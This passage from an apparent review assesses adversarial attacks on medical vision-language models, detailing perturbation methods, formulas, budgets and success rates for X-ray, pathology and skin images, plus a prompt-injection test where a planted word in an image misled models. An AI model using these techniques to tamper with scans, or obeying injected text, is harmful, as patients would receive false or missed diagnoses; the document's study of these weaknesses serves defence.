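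The size of the change is another reason for care, because the budget is an average across pixels. A fifth of it is spread evenly over the whole image, and the rest goes to the regions that match the image's description. Suppose those regions cover a quarter of an X-ray and are weighted equally. At an average budget of 8 grey steps, pixels in those regions can then change by up to 27 steps and all other pixels by less than 2. A change of 27 steps across the lungs is much more likely to be visible than one of 8, and a doctor checking for faint haze would be looking there. These X-rays therefore need a second reading by a radiologist more than most.

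### Normal X-rays reported as pneumonia

The *Medusa* experiments tested whether an attacker can make a system falsely report a disease chosen in advance. In the target system, a CLIP-style model called the retriever compares the patient's X-ray with a collection of reports and picks the five closest. LLaVA, or its medical version LLaVA-Med, then writes a report based on the X-ray and those five texts. For the pneumonia test, the collection held 1,000 reports of pneumonia and 1,000 normal ones. The oedema (fluid in the lungs) test used a collection of the same size and balance.

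The researchers took 100 chest X-rays that the system consistently read as normal. They used other models as surrogates to perturb each image to match reports of a chosen disease instead of its own report. The language model DeepSeek then judged whether the system's new report described that disease. To check DeepSeek, three annotators with medical expertise labelled 500 of the system's reports, and DeepSeek agreed with the majority label on 96.6% of them.

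The table gives the share of normal X-rays for which LLaVA-Med reported the chosen disease, with three different retrievers.

| Budget | Disease | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Pneumonia | 98% | 14% | 48% |
| 2/255 | Oedema | 83% | 11% | 39% |
| 8/255 | Pneumonia | 98% | 63% | 66% |
| 8/255 | Oedema | 90% | 52% | 68% |
| 32/255 | Pneumonia | 99% | 87% | 93% |
| 32/255 | Oedema | 94% | 73% | 82% |

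The attack's success depended heavily on the retriever. At 2/255 the attack caused a false pneumonia finding in 98% of cases with PMC-CLIP and in 14% with MONET. Replacing LLaVA-Med with plain LLaVA changed the pneumonia rates by less than ten percentage points at 2/255 and 8/255. The false findings therefore seem to come mostly from the retrieved reports and depend less on the model that writes the text. The highest rates with MONET and BiomedCLIP required a perturbation of up to 32/255, an eighth of the brightness range. Many readers would notice a change that large in the smooth dark areas of an X-ray.

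Fabrication was easier in this test than it would be in a hospital because half of the reports in the collection described the target disease, pneumonia. If a perturbation had only scrambled an image's features, so that the retriever picked five reports at random, at least three would have described pneumonia half of the time. A collection that covered dozens of diseases would be a much harder test of whether the attacker can steer the system to one of them.

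ENS, an older attack that the researchers ran for comparison, also gave odd results. With BiomedCLIP as the retriever, it produced pneumonia reports for 31% of the X-rays at 2/255 but only 28% at 32/255, a budget sixteen times as large. The retriever may have returned some pneumonia reports whatever the perturbation, even though the researchers had kept only X-rays that the system read as normal. With PMC-CLIP, ENS reached at least 96% at every budget, so near-total success with that retriever is weak evidence of how effective any particular attack is.

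Perturbing a scan changes which reports the system retrieves, but an attacker can also change what those reports contain without touching the scan. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies attackers who plant false reports in the reference collection. In one example, a normal report that began "No acute cardiopulmonary process" became "Mild cardiopulmonary process noted", with a mildly enlarged heart and slight opacities at the base of both lungs. Two careful radiologists could disagree about findings this mild.

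### Is it easier to hide a finding or to invent one?

Most of these experiments cannot answer this question. The *Medusa* test used only normal X-rays, so it could measure invented findings but not omitted ones. Pramana and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy under PGD, which does not distinguish an overlooked fracture from an imaginary one. The CT attack caused both kinds of error. *VSF-Med* also cites some evidence of omission alone, a 2025 study by Rafferty and colleagues in which targeted perturbations made a model overlook a pneumothorax, but does not give the size of the perturbations.

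One experiment with forged scans gives rates for both added and erased nodules. *CT-GAN* (2019) used a neural network to add lung nodules to CT scans or erase them, and three radiologists with two to seven years of experience then read 100 scans each, spending about ten minutes on a scan. According to a later review, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), they judged 99% of the scans with added nodules malignant and 94% of those with removed nodules healthy. The added nodules averaged 14.4 mm across, large enough to be hard to miss. The five-point gap is too small, on so few scans, to show that adding nodules is easier than erasing them. Because the scans were forged, the rates are also weak evidence of how a model responds to an adversarial perturbation.

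For report generators, omission should be easier than invention, because models trained in the usual way to write CT reports tend to fall back on a few stock reports and leave out rare abnormalities. Suppose that, for a scan with a small nodule, a model gives "The lungs are clear" a probability of 20%. The loss described in the previous section is then 1.6, and the attacker has to bring it below 0.69 to be sure of getting that sentence. Suppose that, for a healthy scan, the same model gives "There is an 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" a probability of one in a million. The loss is then 13.8, so the attacker has to reduce it much further. These probabilities are made up, but models do give stock phrases higher probabilities than specific measurements. This fits with Schlarmann and Hein's finding that longer, more specific sentences were harder to force.

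The argument depends on the finding. A model is unlikely to give "The lungs are clear" a probability as high as 20% for a scan with a large mass or a collapsed lung, so the most dangerous omissions may also be the hardest to induce. Fabricating "mild opacities at the lung bases" takes a much smaller perturbation than fabricating a nodule with a stated size, because models often write general phrases like that.

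Fabrication also has its own advantage, because the attacker can place an invented finding wherever the model is easiest to fool and needs only one sentence to mention it. To hide a real finding, the attacker has to neutralise the particular patches that show it and keep it out of the entire report, including the summary at the end. Language models tend to stay consistent with text they have already generated, which makes hiding a finding easier, since a model that has written "no nodules" near the top is less likely to describe one further down.

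Researchers need to compare invented and omitted findings directly, using the same model, the same perturbation budget and findings of the same size. They would perturb scans so that the model reports a nodule in healthy patients and omits one in patients who have it, then subtract the errors it makes on the unaltered scans.

### How precisely the attacker can choose

Zhang and colleagues' attack did not let the attacker choose the diagnosis, and the switch to COVID-19 in their example was one of several possible outcomes. Irshad and colleagues' attack targeted particular high-risk changes to the report, with the help of an altered prompt. With *Medusa*, the attacker chose pneumonia or oedema and often got the chosen condition, though from a collection in which the only alternative was a normal report.

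To count as a success in the *Medusa* tests, a report also needed only to describe the attacker's target disease, whatever side, size or wording the system gave. This is much easier than forcing an exact sentence, and for many purposes it would be enough. A doctor who reads a draft describing pneumonia may order treatment whichever lung it names. An attacker who wanted a specific operation on a specific lobe would need much finer control than the *Medusa* tests measured.

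## Are pathology and dermatology models vulnerable in the same way?

Pathology models are vulnerable in the same way. An attacker can compute a single pattern once and use it to spoil a model's output for almost any piece of tissue. Most of this evidence comes from models that sort tissue into types, though, and the effect was much smaller on an assistant that answers questions about whole slides. There have been few experiments of any kind on dermatology models.

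### Early attacks on tissue images

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, usually stained with dyes that turn cell nuclei blue-purple and their surroundings pink. A scanner makes an image of the glass slide, and software cuts the image into small square tiles.

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier that recognised tumour cells in tiles of breast tissue with 89% accuracy. PGD flipped its answer on every tile, even with a limit of half a grey step, just enough for a pixel to round to the next value. They also computed one pattern from the tumour tiles in their training set and added it to new tumour tiles. The classifier then missed the tumour in 319 of the 376 tiles (84.8%) it had previously got right. They tried the pattern only on tumour tiles, so it may have pushed every tile towards "no tumour".

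To check that the tissue still looked the same, a pathologist examined 20 of the tumour tiles in both original and perturbed form, going through the full set twice. The pathologist found tumour in 17 and then 18 of the originals, and in 18 of the perturbed tiles both times, so the classifier's new answers were errors.

Thota, Veerla and colleagues (2024) published the first attack on a pathology vision-language model in *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model*. They targeted PLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on about 208,000 pathology images with descriptions, including material from medical Twitter. PLIP had to match each of 7,180 tiles from 50 patients with bowel cancer to one of nine tissue types. The attackers had full access to the model, and ten steps of PGD were enough to make it choose their label for every tile. In two of the nine published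 examples, PLIP labelled a tumour-free tile as tumour with about 98% confidence.

The size of these changes is uncertain because Thota and colleagues give the perturbation budget as 0.3 without a scale. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that would be 77 grey steps, which would be easily visible. If they applied it after the rescaling that CLIP-style models normally use, it would be about 20 steps. Most perturbed tiles scored above 0.90 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, and this fits the smaller figure better.

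### One pattern for every tile

In 2025, Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed a pattern that works on tiles of any tissue type and on several models. They used UNI2-h, an openly available vision encoder for pathology, and 900 tiles of bowel tissue, 100 from each of nine types. The pattern $p$ solves

$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le 20}\; \sum_{i=1}^{900} \cos\left(f(I_i + M \odot p),\, f(I_i)\right)$$

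Here $f$ is the encoder, $I_i$ is a tile, and the limit is 20 grey steps out of 255. The cosine measures how similar the perturbed tile's features are to the original's, and PGD changes the pattern to make them as dissimilar as possible. The attack has no target diagnosis. The mask $M$ switches off parts of the pattern during the computation.

The mask is there because a pattern computed on one encoder tends to rely on that encoder's peculiarities. UNI2-h divides a tile into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and mixes information between them through a mechanism called attention, which each encoder learns to do in its own way. At every step, Wang and colleagues added the pattern to only 130 randomly chosen squares, so that no part of it could depend on another part being present. They also left attention out of the gradient calculation (attention dropping), so that PGD could not improve the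 pattern by redirecting the encoder's attention and had to disrupt the features of individual squares.

Both restrictions rule out strategies that work well on UNI2-h. Without the restrictions, the pattern harmed UNI2-h more and other encoders less. The squares' own features are more alike across encoders, since every pathology encoder has to represent structures such as nuclei.

With the restrictions in place, UNI2-h's accuracy on new tiles fell from 97.37% to 12.27%, close to random guessing among nine types. The same pattern cut the accuracy of Virchow2, another pathology encoder, from 97.23% to 25.52% and that of Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%, although the researchers had used neither model to compute it. Random noise under the same limit had almost no effect.

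A perturbation designed to work on all tiles is weaker on each tile than one computed for that tile alone. When the researchers computed a separate perturbation for every tile, accuracy on those tiles fell to zero, but the same perturbations left accuracy on other tiles at 95%. A perturbation designed for one tissue type cut accuracy on new tiles of that type to about 30%. An attacker who wants to hide cancer knows the tissue type in advance, so tissue-specific perturbations may be the most practical for causing missed findings.

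The pattern also worked on tissue from other sources. On six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, the first version of the study reported a fall of about 20 percentage points. In the journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report falls of 16.1 to 51.6 points across the encoders. They also acknowledge that the pattern was clearly visible on these images, though hard to see on the bowel tiles. Two encoders with the older convolutional design, which does not divide a tile into squares, also failed. One of them, KimiaNet, fell from 87.21% to 57.51% on the TCGA tiles.

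Up close, the pattern contains dark specks that resemble scattered cell nuclei. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that all pathology encoders attend to nuclei, so false ones distract them effectively. The resemblance also raises doubt about what counts as an adversarial perturbation, because pathologists use the number and shape of nuclei to diagnose cancer. The tissue's medical content is unchanged if the specks are faint enough to ignore, but the attack has partly forged the slide if a pathologist would count some of them as cells. A blind reading like the one Foote and colleagues arranged would show which is the case.

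### From encoders to models that write

UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath are image encoders and do not write text. Wang and colleagues measured their accuracy by training a simple linear classifier on each encoder's features for unaltered tiles, then testing it on the features of perturbed tiles. The results show that the perturbed features no longer separate tissue types, but not what a report would contain.

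Developers build text-writing models on encoders like these. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Integrated Deep Learning and Multiagent Vision-Language Frameworks*, PLIP is the vision encoder of PathologyVLM, which answers questions about tissue images. *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* notes that developers can also couple UNI, an encoder from the same family as UNI2-h, with a model that generates text, so an attack on the encoder should also affect the text. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows this outside medicine, where a perturbation computed on the vision encoder alone made a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

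The universal pattern gives the attacker less control than that. After the attack, features from all nine tissue types collapsed into one tight cluster. Given nearly the same features for fat, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) and tumour, a language model might write much the same text about all three, but we can't tell from the cluster alone whether that text would mention cancer. An attacker who wants a particular false finding would have to pull the features towards those of tissue that shows it.

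The 2026 tests included two systems that work with text, CONCH and SlideChat. CONCH is a CLIP-style model for pathology. SlideChat is an assistant that answers questions about whole slides and uses CONCH as its encoder. For SlideChat, the researchers computed a new pattern on CONCH itself.

| System | Task | Pattern computed on its own encoder? | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
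| UNI2-h with classifier | Tissue type of a tile | Yes | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 with classifier | Tissue type of a tile | No | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath with classifier | Tissue type of a tile | No | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| CONCH with classifier | Tissue type of a tile | No | 95.6% | 78.9% |
| CONCH | Matching a tile to a text label | No | 79.1% | 69.8% |
| SlideChat | Oestrogen receptor status | Yes | 79.3% | 60.6% |
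| SlideChat | Progesterone receptor status | Yes | 70.4% | 61.2% |
| SlideChat | All questions about slides | Yes | 54.2% | 49.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage to individual tiles accumulates and compromises the diagnosis of the whole slide, but the overall figures support a weaker claim. When the attackers had access to the model's encoder, SlideChat lost five points and UNI2-h lost 85. SlideChat's score also had less room to fall, since it answered barely half of the questions correctly on unaltered slides.

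Some of SlideChat's correct answers may not have depended on the image. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) tests 17 pathology models with a blank slide, a whole slide and the lesion alone to see whether more relevant tissue improves their answers. If a model can guess an answer from the question alone, perturbing the image won't change that part of its score. A blank-slide score for SlideChat would show how much of its 54.2% an attacker could remove.

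The fall on oestrogen receptors matters more for patients. Breast tumours with these receptors usually respond to drugs that block the hormone, so a wrong answer could lead a doctor to withhold a useful treatment or give a useless one. The drop of almost 19 points does not show which of these errors became more common.

### Skin images

Evidence for models that describe skin images is thin. Finlayson and colleagues fooled a skin classifier in 2018, but it chose between labels and did not write text. Among the more recent experiments, the one by Pramana and colleagues has the largest set of skin images, with 1,306 test questions about dermoscopy images (magnified, lit close-ups of the skin). Under PGD, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 23.5% for a general-purpose model that they had trained on medical questions, and from 74% to 60% for MedGemma without further training. The questions were multiple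 choice, so the models did not have to describe the skin. *When Background Matters* describes an attack on several kinds of medical image that alters only the background, which on a skin image would be the area around the lesion.

A dermatology experiment had a more dramatic result, but it used prompt injection rather than adversarial perturbations. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, showed GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 dermoscopy images of 26 harmless moles and 26 melanomas, all confirmed under the microscope. When they put a single false word, "benign" or "malign", in a corner of the image or in the file's metadata, accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 2%. The models followed the word, and a model that simply repeated it would score zero because it was always wrong. The result is little evidence of how easily a change in skin texture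 or colour would mislead the same models.

All three models did little better than chance on the unaltered images, which matters for any later experiment with perturbations. Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas, so a perturbation could make it miss only four more.

### What the type of image changes

Colour should help an attacker, who can change three values per pixel instead of one. Suppose a linear classifier has three weights per pixel, one for each colour channel, equal in size but with random signs. Changing each channel separately gives the attacker the full effect of all three weights, whereas making the pixel lighter or darker moves the channels together, so the weights partly cancel and on average half of the effect remains. This fits the query-based attack on MedGemma, which worked better with colour changes than with brightness changes alone.

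Results from Pramana and colleagues are mixed on whether colour images are more vulnerable than greyscale ones. Under PGD and without further training, MedGemma lost an average of 12 points on the three image types that are mostly in colour (skin, microscopy and photographs of the retina) and 16 on the five greyscale types. Qwen3-VL lost 22 points on the colour types and 16 on the greyscale ones. The comparison is not a clean test because their PGD formula has no term that keeps a grey image grey, so the attack may have tinted the X-rays and had the same freedom on every type of image. In a hospital, an X-ray file normally stores a single brightness value per pixel, so an attacker who alters the file cannot add a tint.

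Colour also matters in diagnosing skin disease. *Vision-Language Models and Automated Grading of Atopic Dermatitis* (2025) lists redness among the signs doctors use to grade this form of eczema. A perturbation that makes a whole rash slightly redder may change the correct grade as well as the model's answer. On tissue slides, by contrast, dye strength varies between laboratories, and pathologists ignore this variation. *PathGLS* (2026), a method for scoring models that write pathology reports, therefore alters the stain colours and lowers a model's score if its report changes. An attacker could hide a perturbation within the normal variation. The fine texture of tissue also hides small changes better than the smooth dark areas of an X-ray do.

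Pathology slides are larger than other medical images. A slide of one billion pixels yields about 20,000 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, although many show only empty glass. Wang and colleagues used 100 PGD steps per tile, so perturbing every tile separately would take about two million gradient calculations. Their universal pattern took 9,000, or about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and an attacker can reuse it on every slide.

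Wang and colleagues added the pattern to tiles that the software had already cut out. An attacker who alters the stored slide would have to predict the tiles' position and magnification to keep the pattern aligned with them. The researchers saw a grid in the pattern that matches the squares into which the encoder divides each tile, so a shift of a few pixels could weaken the effect. The two convolutional encoders also failed, which suggests that part of the effect would survive a shift.

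The number of tiles probably also makes fabricating a finding easier than hiding one. If an assistant reports cancer whenever a few tiles look malignant, an attacker can fabricate a tumour by altering a few tiles, but must alter every tumour tile to hide a real one, which could mean thousands for a large tumour. A tiny deposit of cancer in a lymph node may occupy only a handful of tiles, so it would be much easier to hide. If the assistant instead averages over all tiles, altering a few would hardly change the average.

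Skin photographs come from ordinary handheld cameras, and patients often take them at home in varying light and at varying distances, so an unusual colour cast or some graininess would not look suspicious. But patients can take a second photograph within seconds. A perturbation computed for the first file will usually not work on the second, so a finding that appears in only one of them is worth checking.

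## Can an attacker succeed without access to the model's internals?

An attacker can often succeed without the model's weights. They can query the target, or they can mount a transfer attack, which uses a perturbation computed on an open surrogate model. The attack that left GPT-4.1 wrong about 61% of perturbed chest X-rays was a transfer attack. Success rates on other commercial models and other medical images have been as low as 6%.

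### The same images with and without the weights

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, attacked MedGemma with and without access to its weights. They used 18 images of pathologically confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. With the weights, PGD and similar methods succeeded more than 80% of the time. When they instead computed the perturbations on three open surrogate models, OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BLIP, the attacks succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-5, 37% on MedGemma, 17% on Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

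Using surrogate models instead of MedGemma's own weights cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 37%. But MedGemma's weights are public, so a real attacker would have no reason to use surrogates against it. The 80% figure is therefore more relevant to a hospital that runs MedGemma. The 37% figure is a rough guide to how a similar model with secret weights might fare.

The differences between the commercial models come from only 18 images, so 17% would be three images and 6% would be one. The 37% rate does not correspond to a whole number of images, so the rates probably combine several attempts per image, perhaps one for each surrogate. The abstract reporting this work omits the perturbation budget and the criterion for success. Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment could not measure how often an attacker can make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

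### Changing only the background

A larger study, *When Background Matters*, describes an attack called MedFocusLeak, which leaves the diagnostically important part of the image unchanged. The study's 1,000 medical images came from public datasets and included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasounds, mammograms and skin images.

The attack starts with a false report, which a GPT-4 model creates by swapping a few words in the correct findings, for example "left" for "right" or "mild" for "moderate". The researchers write the false findings onto a blank white image, then refine the image and the wording in turn with surrogate models. The perturbed scan should match the features of this target image. An image of words probably works as a target because CLIP encoders learn from captioned web images, many of which contain writing.

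MedSAM, an open model that outlines structures in medical images, then marks the region a doctor would examine. From the rest of the image, the attack picks the ten largest square patches and changes only those:

$$I_{adv} = I + M \odot \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the ten squares and 0 elsewhere. Over 300 steps, PGD adjusts $\delta$ so that random crops of the altered scan have features similar to those of random crops of the target image. The perturbation is optimized against four surrogate CLIP encoders at once so that it does not depend on the peculiarities of one.

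A model might still base its answer on the untouched tumour. The researchers therefore added a term that concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch contributes to the words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{attn} = \log A_{fg} - \log A_{bg}$$

Here $A_{fg}$ is the total attention on the diagnostic region and $A_{bg}$ the total on the altered background. The term is 1.39 when 80% of the attention falls on the tumour region and 20% on the background, and −1.39 when the shares are reversed. PGD lowers this term along with the feature loss, which moves attention away from the tumour. CLIP encoders process images and text separately, so they have no cross-attention between words and image patches. The attack must take these attention weights from some other model, but the researchers list only CLIP encoders as surrogates.

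Keeping the perturbation in the background makes it much more likely that the medical content is unchanged, whereas attacks that alter the lungs themselves risk changing it. The researchers expect the attack to work less well on pathology slides, where tissue can fill nearly the whole image and leave little background to perturb.

### Results on six models

A GPT-4 model measured success by comparing the target model's findings for the original and perturbed images and rating the change from 0 to 1. It gave high ratings to plausible changes in a diagnostic detail and ratings near 0 to text that now described another kind of scan. The table gives the resulting figures for MedFocusLeak and for the best of five older attacks that were designed for everyday photographs.

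| Target model | Type | MedFocusLeak | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | Open, general-purpose | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Open, general-purpose | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Open, medical | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | Closed, general-purpose | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, general-purpose | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Open, medical, trained to reason | 0.40 | 0.35 |

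The researchers call this figure a score in some places and a rate in others. The 0.48 for GPT-5 may mean that the attack succeeded on 48% of images, or that the average rating was 0.48, which the judge's instructions classify as a partial or ambiguous success. The judge also compared two outputs of the same model without checking either against the correct findings, so an attack would count as successful even if it changed a wrong answer into a right one.

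In one published example, a model that had described a mass in the left temporal lobe on a brain MRI reported no abnormal masses after the attack. In another, the attack changed the reported finding from a possible melanocytic lesion (a growth of pigment cells, often harmless) to a suspected melanoma. The attack can cause both missed and fabricated findings, but the overall figures do not separate them.

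Success varied with the type of image on some models. On BioMedLlama-Vision it ranged from 0.29 for mammograms to 0.93 for MRI scans, while on GPT-5 it stayed between 0.45 and 0.51 for all six types.

MedFocusLeak's advantage over older attacks is smaller than the text of *When Background Matters* suggests. The text gives MedFocusLeak a combined score for effect and image similarity of 0.408 on GPT-5, nearly double the 0.225 it gives for the strongest older attack. However, the paper's results table lists 0.33 for an older attack, AttackVLM, which reduces the improvement to between a fifth and a quarter. The appendix defines the combined score as a geometric mean, which would give MedFocusLeak 0.64, but the reported 0.408 is the effect score of 0.48 multiplied by the similarity of 0.85.

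The scoring may also have put the older attacks at a disadvantage, because a judge that gives almost no credit when the text describes another kind of scan would penalise an attack that pushes an X-ray towards something unrelated. One older attack, FOA-Attack, scored 0.07 on GPT-5 compared with 0.34 for M-Attack, although the two perform about equally well on everyday photographs against newer OpenAI models.

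Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated 30 perturbed images per image type for each of three attacks. On a five-point scale for how misleading the text was, MedFocusLeak scored 3.94, FOA-Attack 3.3 and M-Attack 3.1. Their image quality scores, in the same order, were 3.5, 1.5 and 3.1, where 3 means the perturbation is noticeable but the image is still readable and 5 means the image looks the same as the original. The researchers call the perturbations imperceptible, but an average of 3.5 means the interns often noticed something.

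### Which parts of the attack matter

The researchers also ran weakened versions of the attack on three of the models.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Image part only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Text part only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Without the attention term | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Budget of 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
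| Budget of 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Without one of the four surrogates (ViT-G) | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

At 4/255, a quarter of the full budget, the attack was weaker but kept more than half of its effect on all three models. However, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.25 for MedVLM-R1 comes from the perturbation, because there is no score for two runs on the same unaltered scan.

The text part contributed more than the image part, so it matters whether the target model also received an altered prompt. If it did, the results would be weaker evidence of what a tampered scan can do by itself. *When Background Matters* is inconsistent about this. Its conclusion describes changes to both image and text inputs, its threat model lets the attacker alter the prompt, and the captions of its examples attribute the wrong diagnoses to text perturbations. But its evaluation appendix states that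 the target model received the same prompt for the original and the perturbed image.

The image similarity scores support the appendix. The "text part only" version changed the image too, since the similarity between original and perturbed images was 0.81, and an untouched scan would score 1. The altered text therefore most likely serves only to build the target image, and the target model sees a perturbed scan with a normal question. If so, the examples for GPT-5 and the medical version of Llama show the effects of altered images, although the captions attribute them to perturbed text.

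A transfer attack can depend heavily on one surrogate, as the last row of the table shows. Without the ViT-G encoder, whose developers and training images differed from those of the other surrogates, the attack almost completely failed on Gemini and MedVLM-R1.

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one likely reason attacks transfer better to some models than to others is the size of the squares into which an encoder cuts an image. Using everyday photographs, their attacks with two CLIP surrogates that had 14-pixel squares succeeded on 94% of images against GPT-4o but only 6% against Claude 3.7. With two surrogates that had 32-pixel squares, the rates were 79% and 70%. The low rate that Shiroshima and Takemoto measured on Claude 4 Sonnet may therefore partly reflect their choice of surrogates. An attacker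 who does not know the target's encoder can use surrogates with several square sizes.

They also found that shifting an image by a few pixels changes which pixels share a square, which changes the whole pattern of the gradient. When successive PGD steps used different random crops of an image, their gradients had almost nothing in common, even where the crops overlapped heavily. Averaging the gradient over ten crops at every step gave a steadier direction, and the resulting perturbations transferred better.

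### Do models that reason resist better?

MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, were harder to mislead than the open general-purpose models. The MedFocusLeak paper concludes that reasoning models are inherently more resistant, but the comparison does not establish this, because the six models also differ in encoder, size and training data. Gemini also scored the same as GPT-5, which the paper does not class as a reasoning model, although OpenAI built it to reason as well.

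A fairer test keeps the model fixed and varies how much it reasons. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, using everyday photographs and five levels of reasoning, from none to very extensive, on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning did not reliably lower the attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with a high level. In one example, GPT-5.5 described the photograph correctly when it answered at once, but described the attacker's target image after reasoning at length.

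Zhao and colleagues attacked o3, an OpenAI model that can reason about images, and succeeded on 98% of photographs. In some cases o3's output mentioned odd visual artefacts but still described the attacker's picture.

This is expected, because reasoning adds text after the encoder has processed the image. If the encoder's features are already wrong, the model reasons from a false premise. Comparing the image with other information, such as the patient's history or an earlier scan, could help, but these experiments did not give the models any.

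### Newer models

The commercial models in the medical experiments were GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors, so the attack success rates are out of date. Attacks on the successors have mostly used everyday photographs.

Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs of photographs and tried to make each model describe the second photograph when shown the first. With four CLIP surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255, they succeeded on 60% of pairs with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two open models of other types as surrogates raised the rates to 73%, 75% and 99%. The attack with only the CLIP surrogates still succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs with the GPT-6 models at 8/255, but on at most 20% at 4/255.

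Newer models have not become steadily harder to attack. M-Attack succeeded on more than 90% of photographs with GPT-4o and on 40% with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests progress at OpenAI, though a newer method brought the success rate partway back up. The newer method succeeded less often on Claude 3.7 (67%) than on GPT-4o (99%), but more often on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on GPT-6 Astra. A hospital therefore cannot assume that if one version of a model resists attack, the next will too.

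These rates probably overstate how easily an attacker could plant a specific medical finding. An attempt counted as a success if a judge model rated the description's similarity to the target picture above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a stricter measure, which required the description to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target picture, success fell to 20% on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The general subject of a picture transfers more easily than its details, and a healthy chest X-ray differs from one with a small nodule only in a detail.

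Making a model miss something in an image may be easier. Nie and colleagues asked models whether photographs contained a given kind of unsafe content, such as violence. On average, the attack reduced the share of unsafe photographs that GPT-5.5 recognised from 76% to 9%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised from 66% to 1%. The models often supported the wrong answer by describing something harmless, such as people walking near a wall. Asking whether a scan shows a collapsed lung is the same kind of question, although violence usually takes up more of a photograph than a collapsed lung does of an X-ray. The perturbations were also large, changing pixels by up to 16 grey steps.

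### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker who can query a model does not need a surrogate. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* describes an attack on MedGemma and Qwen3-VL that relies on the models' scores for the next word. The researchers tested it on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, and concluded from its success that keeping a model's weights secret does not make it safe.

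The attack can require many queries. The abstract gives no count, but the method described earlier takes two queries for each random pattern. With ten patterns per step and 100 steps, it would take 2,000 queries for one image. These would be inexpensive, but a service's request logs would show thousands of nearly identical scans from one account.

The probability scores matter because each test pattern changes the output only slightly. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, A, a probability of 70.2% for one altered copy of a scan and 69.8% for another. The attacker learns that the second pattern helps and changes the pixels in that direction. If the service returned only "A" for both copies, the attacker would learn nothing from comparing them.

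If a service picks its answers partly at random, an attacker can learn a little more by repeating the question and counting the answers. But telling whether an answer appears 70.2% or 69.8% of the time, with reasonable confidence, would take about 100,000 repeats for each copy. So hiding the scores blocks this method in practice, while limiting the number of queries only slows it down.

Other query attacks need only the model's final answer. Nie and colleagues list several from research on image classifiers, including Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack. In the basic version, the attacker starts with an image for which the model already reports a nodule, such as another patient's scan. The attacker then changes it step by step to look more like the healthy scan, keeping only the changes after which the model still reports a nodule. Each query shows only whether a change worked, so these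 attacks usually need many queries. With a report generator, the attacker would also need a rule for deciding whether a free-text report describes a nodule, and random variation between reports would cause mistakes.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target per image | Does hiding scores stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own encoder, if public | The encoder's weights | None | No |
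| Transfer attack | One or more similar open models | None | No |
| Queries with scores | Scores for the next word | Often thousands | Yes |
| Queries with answers only | Final answers | Usually more than with scores | No |

Hiding scores is therefore most useful for a closed model whose encoder differs from every open one, since transfer attacks are least likely to work there. It does little for a service built on MedGemma, because an attacker can download the model and compute the perturbation without querying the service. It also does little for a secretly retrained version that keeps the public encoder, as long as the attacker can guess which encoder it is.

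## How much do the published success rates show?

Published success rates for attacks on medical models range from 6% to 100%. Part of that range reflects real differences between models and attackers, but much of it comes from how researchers count successes, and some of the highest rates would be lower under a stricter count.

### Errors the model was already making

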